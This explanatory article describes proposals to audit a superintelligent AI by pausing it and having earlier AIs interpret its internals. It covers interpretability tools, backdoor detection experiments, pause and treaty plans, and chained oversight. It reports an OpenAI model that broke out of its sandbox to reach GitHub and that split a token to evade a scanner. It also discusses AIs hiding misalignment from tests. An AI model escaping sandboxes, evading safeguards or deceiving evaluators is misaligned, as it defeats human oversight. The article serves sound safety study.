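# Auditing a superintelligent AI by slowing it down and using earlier AIs as interpreters

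## What there is to read inside an AI system

Auditing a superintelligent AI by slowing it down is a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Under the proposal, people would halt or slow such a system and study its internals with ample time and money. Earlier AIs that people already trust would do much of the reading and report what they found. The aim is to learn what the system is trying to do before anyone has to rely on it. No one has yet audited a superintelligence, so all the evidence comes from weaker models.

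An AI system does contain something to read, as the plan assumes, but very little of it is program code. The code that runs a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is short enough for a competent programmer to follow in an afternoon. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits a complete miniature language model into 200 lines of Python, including the code that trains it. Diehl's *GPT-2 in One Function* runs GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 70 lines. Karpathy's fuller system, nanochat, which includes training code and a web page for chatting, has about 8,000 lines, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Someone who read all of this code would learn how the model does its calculations, but not whether it lies.

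The network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training. They start out random. The training program shows the network some text, measures how badly the network predicted what came next, nudges every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in its 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies a model learns this way arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

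### Weights, activations and written reasoning

The parts are easy to see in Karpathy's miniature, which learns from a list of 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan", one letter at a time. It has 4,192 weights, and 64 neurons in the middle. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise.

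Suppose a neuron has only two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.3, so the neuron passes on 0.7. If they are 1 and 3, the sum is 0.5 − 0.9, which is negative, so it passes on zero. The weights are the same in both cases, and the output changes because the inputs do. The 0.7 and the zero are activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes a particular input.

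The weights are useful to an auditor because they encode everything the model would do, even in situations no one has thought to test, but this information is hard to extract. In November 2026, a group at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could identify what a small network had learned to do, such as play the video game Pong, from its weights alone. The networks were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* (2026).

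Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute checking this. They replicated the basic result. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game every time for four networks, and did no better than chance once the researchers shuffled the weights. But when the researchers trained networks on games of their own, Astra mostly recovered where things were on the board and missed how the game worked. On a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player whacks them by pressing nothing. A human can see the same holes in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

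The same team also ran something close to an audit. They trained two small language models of 190 million weights each and poisoned one, so that a secret trigger word made it write gibberish. Astra could read the files but not run any code. It identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the poison came at the end, which is too few to rule out luck. It never found the trigger or described the gibberish. Its main clue was a handful of rare symbols whose weights had moved in only one of the models. Goworek and colleagues think these were traces of the gibberish, which Astra mistook for the trigger. Astra could therefore warn that something was wrong with a model but not identify what, which is useful but falls short of an audit.

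Other tests from the same month had similar results. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave models 42 tasks on networks with between two thousand and seven billion weights. The best models could read small networks but could not yet repair language models.

Activations, unlike weights, show what the model computes on a particular input. In the MIT work, Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter the user. It could once it saw their attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text (*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, 2026). But activations exist only for inputs that somebody runs. An auditor who never enters a poisoned model's trigger word will see outputs and activations much like those of a clean model.

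Larger models also produce a chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before the answer. It is by far the easiest thing to read because it is in plain language, but it is also the easiest to be fooled by. In a mathematics example from Anthropic's post, Claude had the final number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it. Someone who read only the steps would have mistaken them for the calculation.

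### What "slowing it down" can mean

The phrase covers three quite different things, and a point in favour of one may do nothing for the others.

An engineer can run the system step by step with existing technology. She can stop the program after any operation, save every activation, change one of them, let the run continue, and then repeat the process with the same input. Neuroscientists cannot do anything like this with living brains. But slowing the run does not make it easier to understand, because each step is already about as simple as a multiplication or an addition.

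A company or a government can also halt the system's development or release, so that no successor arrives and no one depends on the current model during the study. This gives auditors more calendar time, but they still need a way to read the system.

More people and computing power could also be devoted to studying each model, with or without a halt. The proposal combines a halt with these extra resources, and running a model step by step requires nothing further.

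### The arithmetic of reading everything

A person who read one weight per second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion weights. Some current models have more than twice that many. Willison (2026) gives 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

Following the computation takes even longer. When the network passes numbers from one layer to the next, Karpathy's code uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at each step. A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token, so one with a trillion weights needs roughly two trillion operations per token. At one operation per second, that would take about 63,000 years. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its trillion, which reduces the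 time for one token to about 2,000 years.

| Model | Reading every weight | Working out one token by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's microgpt (4,192 weights) | 70 minutes | about 2 hours, for one letter |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion weights, 32 billion in use at a time) | 31,700 years | about 2,000 years |
| A dense model of 1 trillion weights | 31,700 years | about 63,000 years |

A million people could read a trillion weights in under twelve days. Each of them would have seen a million numbers like −0.180 and 0.191, and none would have learned anything about the model. The same is true of a much smaller model. Anyone can read all of microgpt's weights in 70 minutes, but doing so won't help them understand why it produces "vialan".

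So people can't inspect such a system by reading it, however much they slow it down. They have to work from summaries, which are much shorter descriptions that leave nearly everything out. A summary is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes, and an auditor needs a faithful summary that also keeps the parts that matter. The whole proposal depends on whether summaries that good exist for a very capable AI.

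### The tools for making summaries

Interpretability, the study of what a network's weights and activations represent and compute, has three basic tools for this.

The simplest tool is the probe. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains it with an imaginary AI of three neurons. Researchers have the AI process many texts about cats, average each neuron's activation, and get, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those three numbers define a direction, and when later activations point roughly that way, the AI is probably processing something about cats. The same method works for lying, or for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Probes take little compute, and researchers use them constantly. But a probe detects only what someone thought to look for, and it can fail in contexts that its makers left out. If developers penalise a model during training whenever the probe detects a concept,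 training may move the concept to a different direction that the probe misses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does not count a probe on its own as an explanation of how a network works, because an explanation must correctly predict what happens in experiments where researchers change the network's internals.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so an auditor can't understand a network just by labeling each neuron with one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. If every pair of neurons could stand for a concept,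 for example, 512 neurons would have room for 130,816 concepts. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once, which is true of most text, since a sentence about Korean grammar is rarely also about bread.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues themselves describe a case where a neuron mixes concepts without it. In this case, a network has one on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next word. The network's average error, by the standard measure, is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one situation and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favor firing for two. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons are less muddled than the field had assumed.

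The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first, and it splits them into features, patterns of activation that each stand for one concept. In symbols, it approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number for how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and charges it for every f above zero, so that on any given input only a few features are active. Bricken and colleagues fed theirs eight billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and split that layer into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers picked those totals, which should give an auditor some pause, as the network does not come with a correct number attached. In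 2024 Anthropic reported that it had located millions of concepts inside Claude Sonnet, a model then in public use.

The next couple of years were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams got different maps of the same AI, and that a feature which seemed to mean "God" might also fire on vaguely awe-inspiring text or on text unrelated to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

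Circuit tracing looks for the steps in a model's computation rather than the concepts it represents. Researchers replace parts of the network with a stand-in made of features, then trace which features influenced which others between the prompt and the output. Anthropic used this method to find that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, had the rhyme word ready before it wrote the line that ends with it. Each trace covers only one prompt and describes the stand-in, not the model itself. In Anthropic's first version, the stand-in gave the same output as the real model only about half the time.

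Goworek and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders yield millions of features, and that one recent Anthropic tool produces more text about a model's workings than the model itself writes. At a minute per feature, one person would need about eight working years to read a million features. People could be hired to do that, unlike the 31,700 years, but the work is dull and repetitive, the kind people would like to hand to an AI.

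### If the successor were ordinary code

All of this supposes that a superintelligence would be a trained network. It might not be. An AI could write its successor as ordinary source code, with named parts and rules that a programmer can follow. (This is different from an AI writing the program that trains its successor. That code may be perfectly readable, but the successor's behaviour would still lie in weights that nobody wrote.)

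The Turing Institute team has a small piece of evidence that trained networks are hard to read because of how training arranges the numbers, and that a designed network can be quite clear even when it consists only of weights. The team asked Astra to write, by itself and without any training, the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra used only 815 of the 20,486 weights and left the rest at zero. Two models then translated the network back into Python within minutes without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that the team tested. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also managed the translation, although it could not write a strong Breakout network of its own.

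Astra did much worse on handwritten digits. No short list of rules can distinguish a 4 from a 9 in everybody's handwriting, and the networks Astra wrote were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scores 82%, and ordinary training reaches 97%. Much of what people want from AI is more like recognizing digits than playing Breakout. A far more capable AI might find readable programs for such tasks where Astra could not, but for now, giving up training means giving up most of the ability. Even if a successor were made entirely of readable code, people would still have to check a very large program, and doing that thoroughly takes a lot of work.

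## The case for stopping a system and studying it at length

Understanding a trained network takes even more work than checking a large program, and the obvious answer is to stop and give people time to do it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested this on the company's podcast in 2022. He thought that as AI came close to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can), developers should stop trying to improve performance and analyse their systems in minute detail. They might even "prove things mathematically" about the systems to learn their limits. He wanted the world's top scientists to work on this, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example.

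Hassabis also named signs that the moment had come, such as an AI producing a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that holds up. It is unclear whether anyone would act on them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, which is at least close to a truly original idea, and no general pause followed. Hassabis seems to have said less about stopping in a later interview on the podcast. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's write-up of that interview, expresses disappointment at hearing so little about risks and safety plans.

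Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that people need more time in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which described a race between understanding AI and making it more capable. He wanted a "brain scan" for models that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or to seek power, and said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come years after the systems it was most needed for.

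Amodei does not propose a halt. He thinks AI progress is impossible to stop, and would rather see the United States and its allies build a lead of a year or two over China and spend part of it on interpretability. By his own timeline, that would cover only part of the gap unless interpretability advances faster than he expects. Anthropic has set an earlier and looser goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

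### What a halted network offers

Unlike a neuroscientist, who has only one copy of each brain, someone studying a halted network can make a thousand copies and can record and replay every step. She can ask each copy a slightly different question and compare the results, and no copy will be affected by the previous test. If the developer saved versions during training, she can check them to see when a behavior first appeared.

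An auditor can also edit the network, which is probably the biggest advantage, because it lets her test an explanation of the system's thinking. Nobody can test an account of a human thought this way. Amodei gives the example of asking Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation is that the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Anthropic's researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

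All this is already possible with today's models, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that before a superintelligence exists, researchers have only its weaker predecessors and do not know what its design will be. Once they have the system itself, they can probe it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly while watching for failures, and perhaps use it for safety research. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". He imagines very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and a slower pace after that.

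Bostrom's model assumes a windfall from studying the system, but no one has had a superintelligence to test this on. The assumption is reasonable if the tools for reading weaker models also work on the new one. If they don't, researchers could have access to the system and still learn very little from it.

### What the work would cost

The best figures for the human labour involved come from circuit tracing. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand a single trace, even for prompts of tens of words.

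Suppose tracing one prompt takes three hours, and a researcher works 2,000 hours a year. A thousand researchers could then trace about 670,000 prompts in a year and would understand about a quarter of them, or roughly 170,000. If each researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing, the total would be $500 million. That figure is a guess, but a large AI company could afford it several times over.

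The money buys little because a trace explains only one token of output. An AI agent that writes 10,000 words of reasoning during a job produces about 13,000 tokens, and tracing them all at three hours each would take one person about 20 years. The thousand researchers would get through about 50 such jobs in a year, and they still wouldn't understand most of the tokens.

In practice, auditors would study a sample of prompts. If they understood 170,000 randomly chosen prompts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that the model goes wrong on fewer than about 1 in 57,000. At that rate, a model that answers a hundred million questions a day could still go wrong some 1,700 times a day. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the quarter of prompts that researchers manage to explain are the easy ones, not a random sample. A hidden aim could well affect the model's answers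 to the other three quarters.

Labelling features takes less work than finding circuits. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If each label took a minute, a thousand people working full time would need three months to label the 30 million and about eight years to label a billion. AI models already write these labels. People were still finding circuits by hand when Amodei wrote, though Anthropic was working on automating that too.

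Automation would greatly increase the hours of study available. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers that are as good as human ones and think 100 times as fast. One of these, running day and night, would do as many hours of thinking in a year as about 440 people, and three would do more than the thousand researchers.

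A billion AIs would supply enough labour, but their methods might still limit the audit. If circuit tracing still explained only one prompt in four, the AIs could explain only that easy quarter, however many prompts they studied. They would have to invent better methods as well as apply the existing ones faster. People would also have to accept nearly all of the findings on the AIs' word, so they would need a reason to trust the AIs.

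### How long to stop

Bostrom's answer is surprisingly short. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching now then gives people longer lives on average if

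(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Few people would take that gamble if they could wait a little and get better odds, and the rest of the paper is about how long to wait. Bostrom divides the time before launch into the years spent building the system and a deliberate pause once it exists. During the pause the risk from AI falls, but about 170,000 people a day go on dying of other causes. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, because by then researchers have gained most of the windfall. It can even be worth speeding up development now to reach the windfall sooner.

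Whether a long delay is worthwhile depends a good deal on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, but notes that counting them can make very long delays worthwhile if the delays make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom also considers the case where researchers can test the system during the pause. In his model, a system with probability r of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability r. If r stays fixed over five tests, a system with an 80% risk would pass them all only about 3 times in 10,000, so the tests would almost certainly expose it. But a system with a 20% risk would pass all five 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Passing all five tests therefore hardly distinguishes between these two risks,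 and a system that does so could still have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Real tests could be worse than this, since a system might recognise them and behave well on purpose. Kokotajlo gives this as a main reason why three months is nowhere near enough. A smart, misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers would not get the quick feedback that lets engineers fix ordinary faults. He also expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, some of which would require restarting a training run with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

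Bostrom favors a short pause because he assumes that safety progress comes quickly at first and then slows. If early progress is slow, or if researchers can't tell whether they are making any, the same reasoning can support waiting much longer. It can also support not waiting at all, if waiting would improve safety too little to justify the deaths during the delay. What has been learned from present models doesn't settle which of these is right.

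### Who would do the inspecting

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence ends in disaster. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, its proposal for what governments should do instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to limit how fast AI improves, and in the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts.

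Plan A would pause AI development just below superintelligence, rather than stop a superintelligence and take it apart. At that level, guards and locked-down data centres might still contain the AIs. Those AIs would then work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) acknowledges that the same precautions would not control a superintelligence. The hope is that these AIs eventually produce something whose safety people can prove. If they don't, the pause can continue.

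The group's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) describes how the inspection would work. Companies would train advanced models only at special sites, with auditors and monitoring devices from both governments. The public could query a database of code, prompts and the AIs' chains of thought. Anyone could buy computing time at the site, run experiments on a half-trained model, or ask an AI to investigate something and write a short report.

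Weights and activations would go into a separate database that no human could view directly, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. So even with years available and two governments backing the plan, people would study the network only by reading the output of programs and AIs that had access to it.

To keep the weights from leaking, the sites would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief with the whole connection could send out a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in under 12 days. Astral Codex Ten says that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades, but that would be true only of a gigantic model. As a better safeguard, the sites would also copy everything they send out to a public database, where other people might notice a leak.

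The case for letting so many people in is that company employees have a conflict of interest and government auditors are few, so more outsiders would catch more mistakes. But they would also learn how to build the systems. The group guesses, very roughly, that 67% of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under this arrangement, against 14% if the researchers lived on a sealed site and could not communicate with anyone outside. It still prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. A reader commenting on the announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, pointed out that nobody can take the information back if the choice turns out to be wrong.

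Openness could also discourage the tests that an audit needs, because a company that can't hide an embarrassing result may decide not to look for one. The transparency plan lists this among its drawbacks.

### A pause at OpenAI in 2026

Plan A is a scenario, but in 2026 OpenAI took a real model, the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture, out of use to work on its safety. OpenAI had trained it to work for long periods without giving up, and it was just as persistent in trying to get past the barriers around it. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the task came with instructions to submit them to GitHub, a public website for code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then submitted the results to GitHub.

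In another test, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves, and rejoined them when it needed the token. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so nobody needed interpretability to see what it was doing.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had happened, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then let staff use it again under monitoring. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the company for stopping and for telling people about it. But he thinks something is fundamentally wrong with a model that keeps looking for ways out, and that catching each attempt will not work for long as models get better at escaping.

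In the report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it could catch the problems because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring. Its tests before deployment had missed them. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step because they were less persistent and found no hole in the sandbox. OpenAI concluded that it has to judge where a whole sequence of actions is heading, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

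The episode shows that a leading company can stop using a model after something alarming happens. It is weak evidence for the rest of the proposal, because the changes OpenAI described were mostly new tests, stronger safeguards and monitoring, and hardly involved interpreting the network's internals.

### Would rivals wait?

A company loses little by stopping a system for two weeks to study it, but a two-year stop is riskier. A competitor may well release an equally powerful system in that time without studying it, and the first company will have lost its lead without achieving anything.

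Amodei's answer is for the United States to get far enough ahead of China that it can stop without being overtaken, which is why he supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. He expects neither country to slow down if both reach powerful AI at the same time. Under this approach, a pause can last only as long as the lead, and the country that is behind has a strong reason to hurry.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the rivals stop together. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that each country could then take the time to become confident in its systems without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Neither would have to trust the other, because each could check. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports the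 group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly build better AIs.

According to Kokotajlo, the checking equipment would cost a few billion dollars and take a year or two to develop. The people making these estimates want the plan to happen, but they put the probability of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happens, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

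A treaty would also last only a limited time. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The group therefore wants to use the time to build better AI researchers under guard, because people who spent a long halt only studying existing systems might not finish before it ended.

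### Stopping before the system exists

Others think that pausing a system once it exists is too late. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure for it, and on research into better algorithms.

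A file of weights on a disk can't do anything, but auditors need the system's activations and answers, so they have to run it. Studying it therefore exposes people to a system that may be hostile and is much cleverer than they are. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the difference in ability to that between a person and a mouse or an ant. He expects such a system to be good at persuasion and manipulation as well as science. It might be able to persuade someone to let it out, even if its sandbox had no flaws.

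The system could also act before the pause begins, because developers have to train and test it before they know what they have built. OpenAI's model reached GitHub during such a test, in order to submit its work. The incident doesn't show that a superintelligence would try to escape, but it does show that developers may need to contain a system before they finish building it.

The AI Futures Project takes this position seriously and calls it Plan S, for "shut it all down". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) quotes the group's view that a full stop is better if the treaty would last and building more capable AIs would add more danger than help, while Plan A is better if the treaty is fragile and those AIs would be both safe and useful. The group leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade.

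If a pause collapsed, the result could be worse than the original race. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms improved during a pause, AI could leap ahead as soon as it ended, and people would have had no practice with the systems in between. A commenter on the Plan A announcement suggests avoiding this by reducing the world's capacity to make chips and banning research into more efficient chips, so that anyone who left the treaty would have to start slowly. These measures would make a full stop safer but would also demand much more of the world economy.

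Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a delay that Bostrom presumes would be very long. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses to help the world through the transition, since they do not expect present-day humans to manage it.

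## The case for using each AI generation to interpret the next

Genetically engineered supergeniuses would need about twenty years to grow up. AIs could become clever inspectors much sooner, but people would need a reason to trust their reports. The second half of the proposal tries to provide one by having people start with an AI weak enough for them to check themselves. Each AI that passes then helps them check a slightly stronger one. Critics doubt that an AI as weak as the first would be much help.

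People test the first AI, model 1, read its chains of thought, examine its internals with the tools they have, and come to trust it. Developers then train model 2. Before anyone relies on model 2, the developers give model 1 its weights, its activations and the versions saved during training. Thousands of copies of model 1 search for hidden aims and bad habits, and people check the most important findings. The developers correct model 2 and have model 1 inspect it again. Once model 2 passes, it becomes the interpreter model and inspects model 3, the new subject model. After enough rounds, the subject is a superintelligence that nobody understands directly, but people have a series of reports that leads back to a model they checked themselves.

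Suppose model 2 has learned to write code that passes its tests without doing the job. Four things all have to go right for this to be corrected. Model 1 has to recognise the cheating, even if it would never have thought of the method itself. It has to see the cheating as a fault, which it may not do if its own training taught it to cheat in the same way, and it has to report what it found honestly. The developers then have to be able to fix the problem. If they simply train model 2 until the bad reports stop, they may only teach it to cheat where model 1 doesn't look.

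### How much the interpreter has to know

Paul Christiano, a founding member of OpenAI's safety team, called this question informed oversight and worked on it years before there were language models worth inspecting. An overseer that rewards an AI for good actions has to know everything the AI knows about how good each action is.

An overseer can be smarter than an AI and still fail to catch its bad work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action, and B rewards it according to B's estimate of the action's true value. If A can't improve on B's estimates, its best strategy is to do good work. But if A knows something about the action that B has missed, A can be rewarded for work that is worse than it looks. For example, a programmer can hide a flaw in ten thousand lines of code, and a much better programmer can read every line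 without finding it. One attempted solution is to use interpretability to let B see A's thought processes.

Model 1 doesn't need to understand everything about its successor, model 2. To judge code that model 2 wrote, model 1 has to find out whether model 2 knows of a flaw in it, but not how model 2 conjugates French verbs.

Christiano later gave the idea a more formal version, which he called universality. An overseer is universal if it is better informed than any computation it oversees, whatever beliefs one might reasonably read into that computation. (One can read beliefs into a chess program from its moves, for example.) Write E₁[X] for the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, and E for the expectations of the person deciding whom to trust. The overseer counts as better informed if

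E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every X and every well-behaved fact Φ about the overseer's estimates and the computation's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a flaw at 70% and the computation's own beliefs put it at 10%. A person who hears both numbers should still say 70%, because the overseer has already taken account of whatever the computation knows.

No fixed overseer could oversee every computation, since some will always be too complex for it. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with its subject and use the subject's weights and activations as hints. In a chain of AIs, however, the interpreter is weaker than its subject. It has to make up for this capability gap with access to the subject, more time and greater numbers.

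One of Christiano's examples shows how hard that could be. Suppose a network predicts people's behaviour by applying rules such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he is lying". An overseer can follow the reasoning and check the rule against the training data. If the network instead simulates every atom in the room, the overseer can replay each step but sees only atoms, and has to work out for itself which of them amount to Bob telling a lie. Christiano hoped that an overseer could search for the connection, but he did not think any of the practical schemes he listed would be universal without further ideas.

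### From an amplified overseer to a company plan

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah was more hopeful about reading networks. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) reports that he thought an audit would give developers a second chance. If the tools show that a network has learned something dangerous, they can discard it and train another, at least as long as the network isn't trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for example to classify pictures containing both cats and dogs as rifles, and another had to identify the change by examining only the network's internals.

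The team was also working on "model diffing", a way to compare two networks concept by concept. That would suit a chain because the interpreter could concentrate on what had changed since the previous model.

Olah expected networks to become harder for people to interpret at some point beyond human level. Hubinger added that the difficulty might come from human limits, and that an "amplified overseer", such as a person with AI assistants, might still understand stronger systems.

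Four years later, OpenAI adopted a version of the chain as company policy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far and have four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The team would build a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher, then run it at vast scale to "iteratively align superintelligence". The AI safety newsletter *AISN 14* took "iteratively" to mean that each aligned system would align a more capable one. Leike told Daniel Filan much the same in *24*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. He said the first AI researcher would work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", which could then bring more brainpower to the problem.

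Aligning a successor is a bigger job than interpreting it, and Leike considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He thought there was a good chance of aligning AI purely through its behaviour. He mainly wanted interpretability as an independent check, which developers would keep out of training so that they did not select models for passing it. His team had already used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2, though Leike admitted that the explanations were generally not very good. To find out whether the checks worked, the team would also deliberately train some models to have a hidden but harmless goal, such as getting someone to say a catchphrase.

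Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed. His schedule called for the automated researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left.

AI safety plans still use the idea, though the team no longer exists. Google DeepMind's plan relies on "amplified oversight", in which AIs help people judge the work of other AIs. It also assumes "approximate continuity", roughly that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the plan, discussed it with Filan (2025) in *45*. Anthropic's plan also has AIs helping to supervise stronger ones.

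Interpretability has a smaller role in the companies' plans than Olah might have hoped. DeepMind's main defences are better training, monitoring and access controls, and it treats interpretability as one of several techniques that could make them more effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a shift towards problems that researchers can test on today's models. So the companies have kept the AI assistants and the gradual approach, but they are not counting on each AI to fully explain the next one's internals.

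### Reasons it might work

No interpreter in the chain has to make sense of a superintelligence from scratch. If model 2 is only slightly better than model 1, most of its workings should be familiar to model 1, which has a fair chance of following the rest. But this requires developers to keep the gaps between models small. Leike himself thinks a very rapid takeoff is reasonably likely, and compares it to game-playing AIs that got much better from one week to the next. A company that trains a much stronger model in one step will lack several of the intermediate models it needs to interpret it.

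Another advantage is that AIs can be copied. Leike imagines automated researchers doing thousands of years' worth of work every week. Even one thousand years a week is the output of about 52,000 people. That would do much to solve the labour problem, but it would help much less with understanding, because copies of a model share the same blind spots. If one copy fails to detect that a pattern of activations amounts to a lie, the others probably will too.

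The interpreter also has complete access to its subject. Leike illustrates how much this helps with a rough calculation. Suppose a single neuron recorded whether the subject thinks a piece of code is bad. Each example of good or bad code would rule out about half the remaining candidates, so 22 examples would be enough to find the right one among the 2.3 million neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Leike acknowledges that real networks spread each concept over many neurons, but he argues that if the knowledge is anywhere in the network, someone who can retrain all the weights should be able to extract it with enough data. This still requires examples known to be good or bad, and for the most advanced work nobody may be able to provide them.

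An interpreter might not need to be nearly as capable as the AI it interprets. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argues in *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* (2026) that people can train a small model to be superhuman at inspection and nothing else. His team trained a version of Llama with eight billion weights to describe what makes a neuron active. Its descriptions predicted the neurons' activations better than GPT-4's did, though GPT-4 was probably about ten times larger. If this works generally, people could use interpreters that are too limited to be dangerous themselves. But describing neurons one at a time falls far short of following a plan made by a much more capable model.

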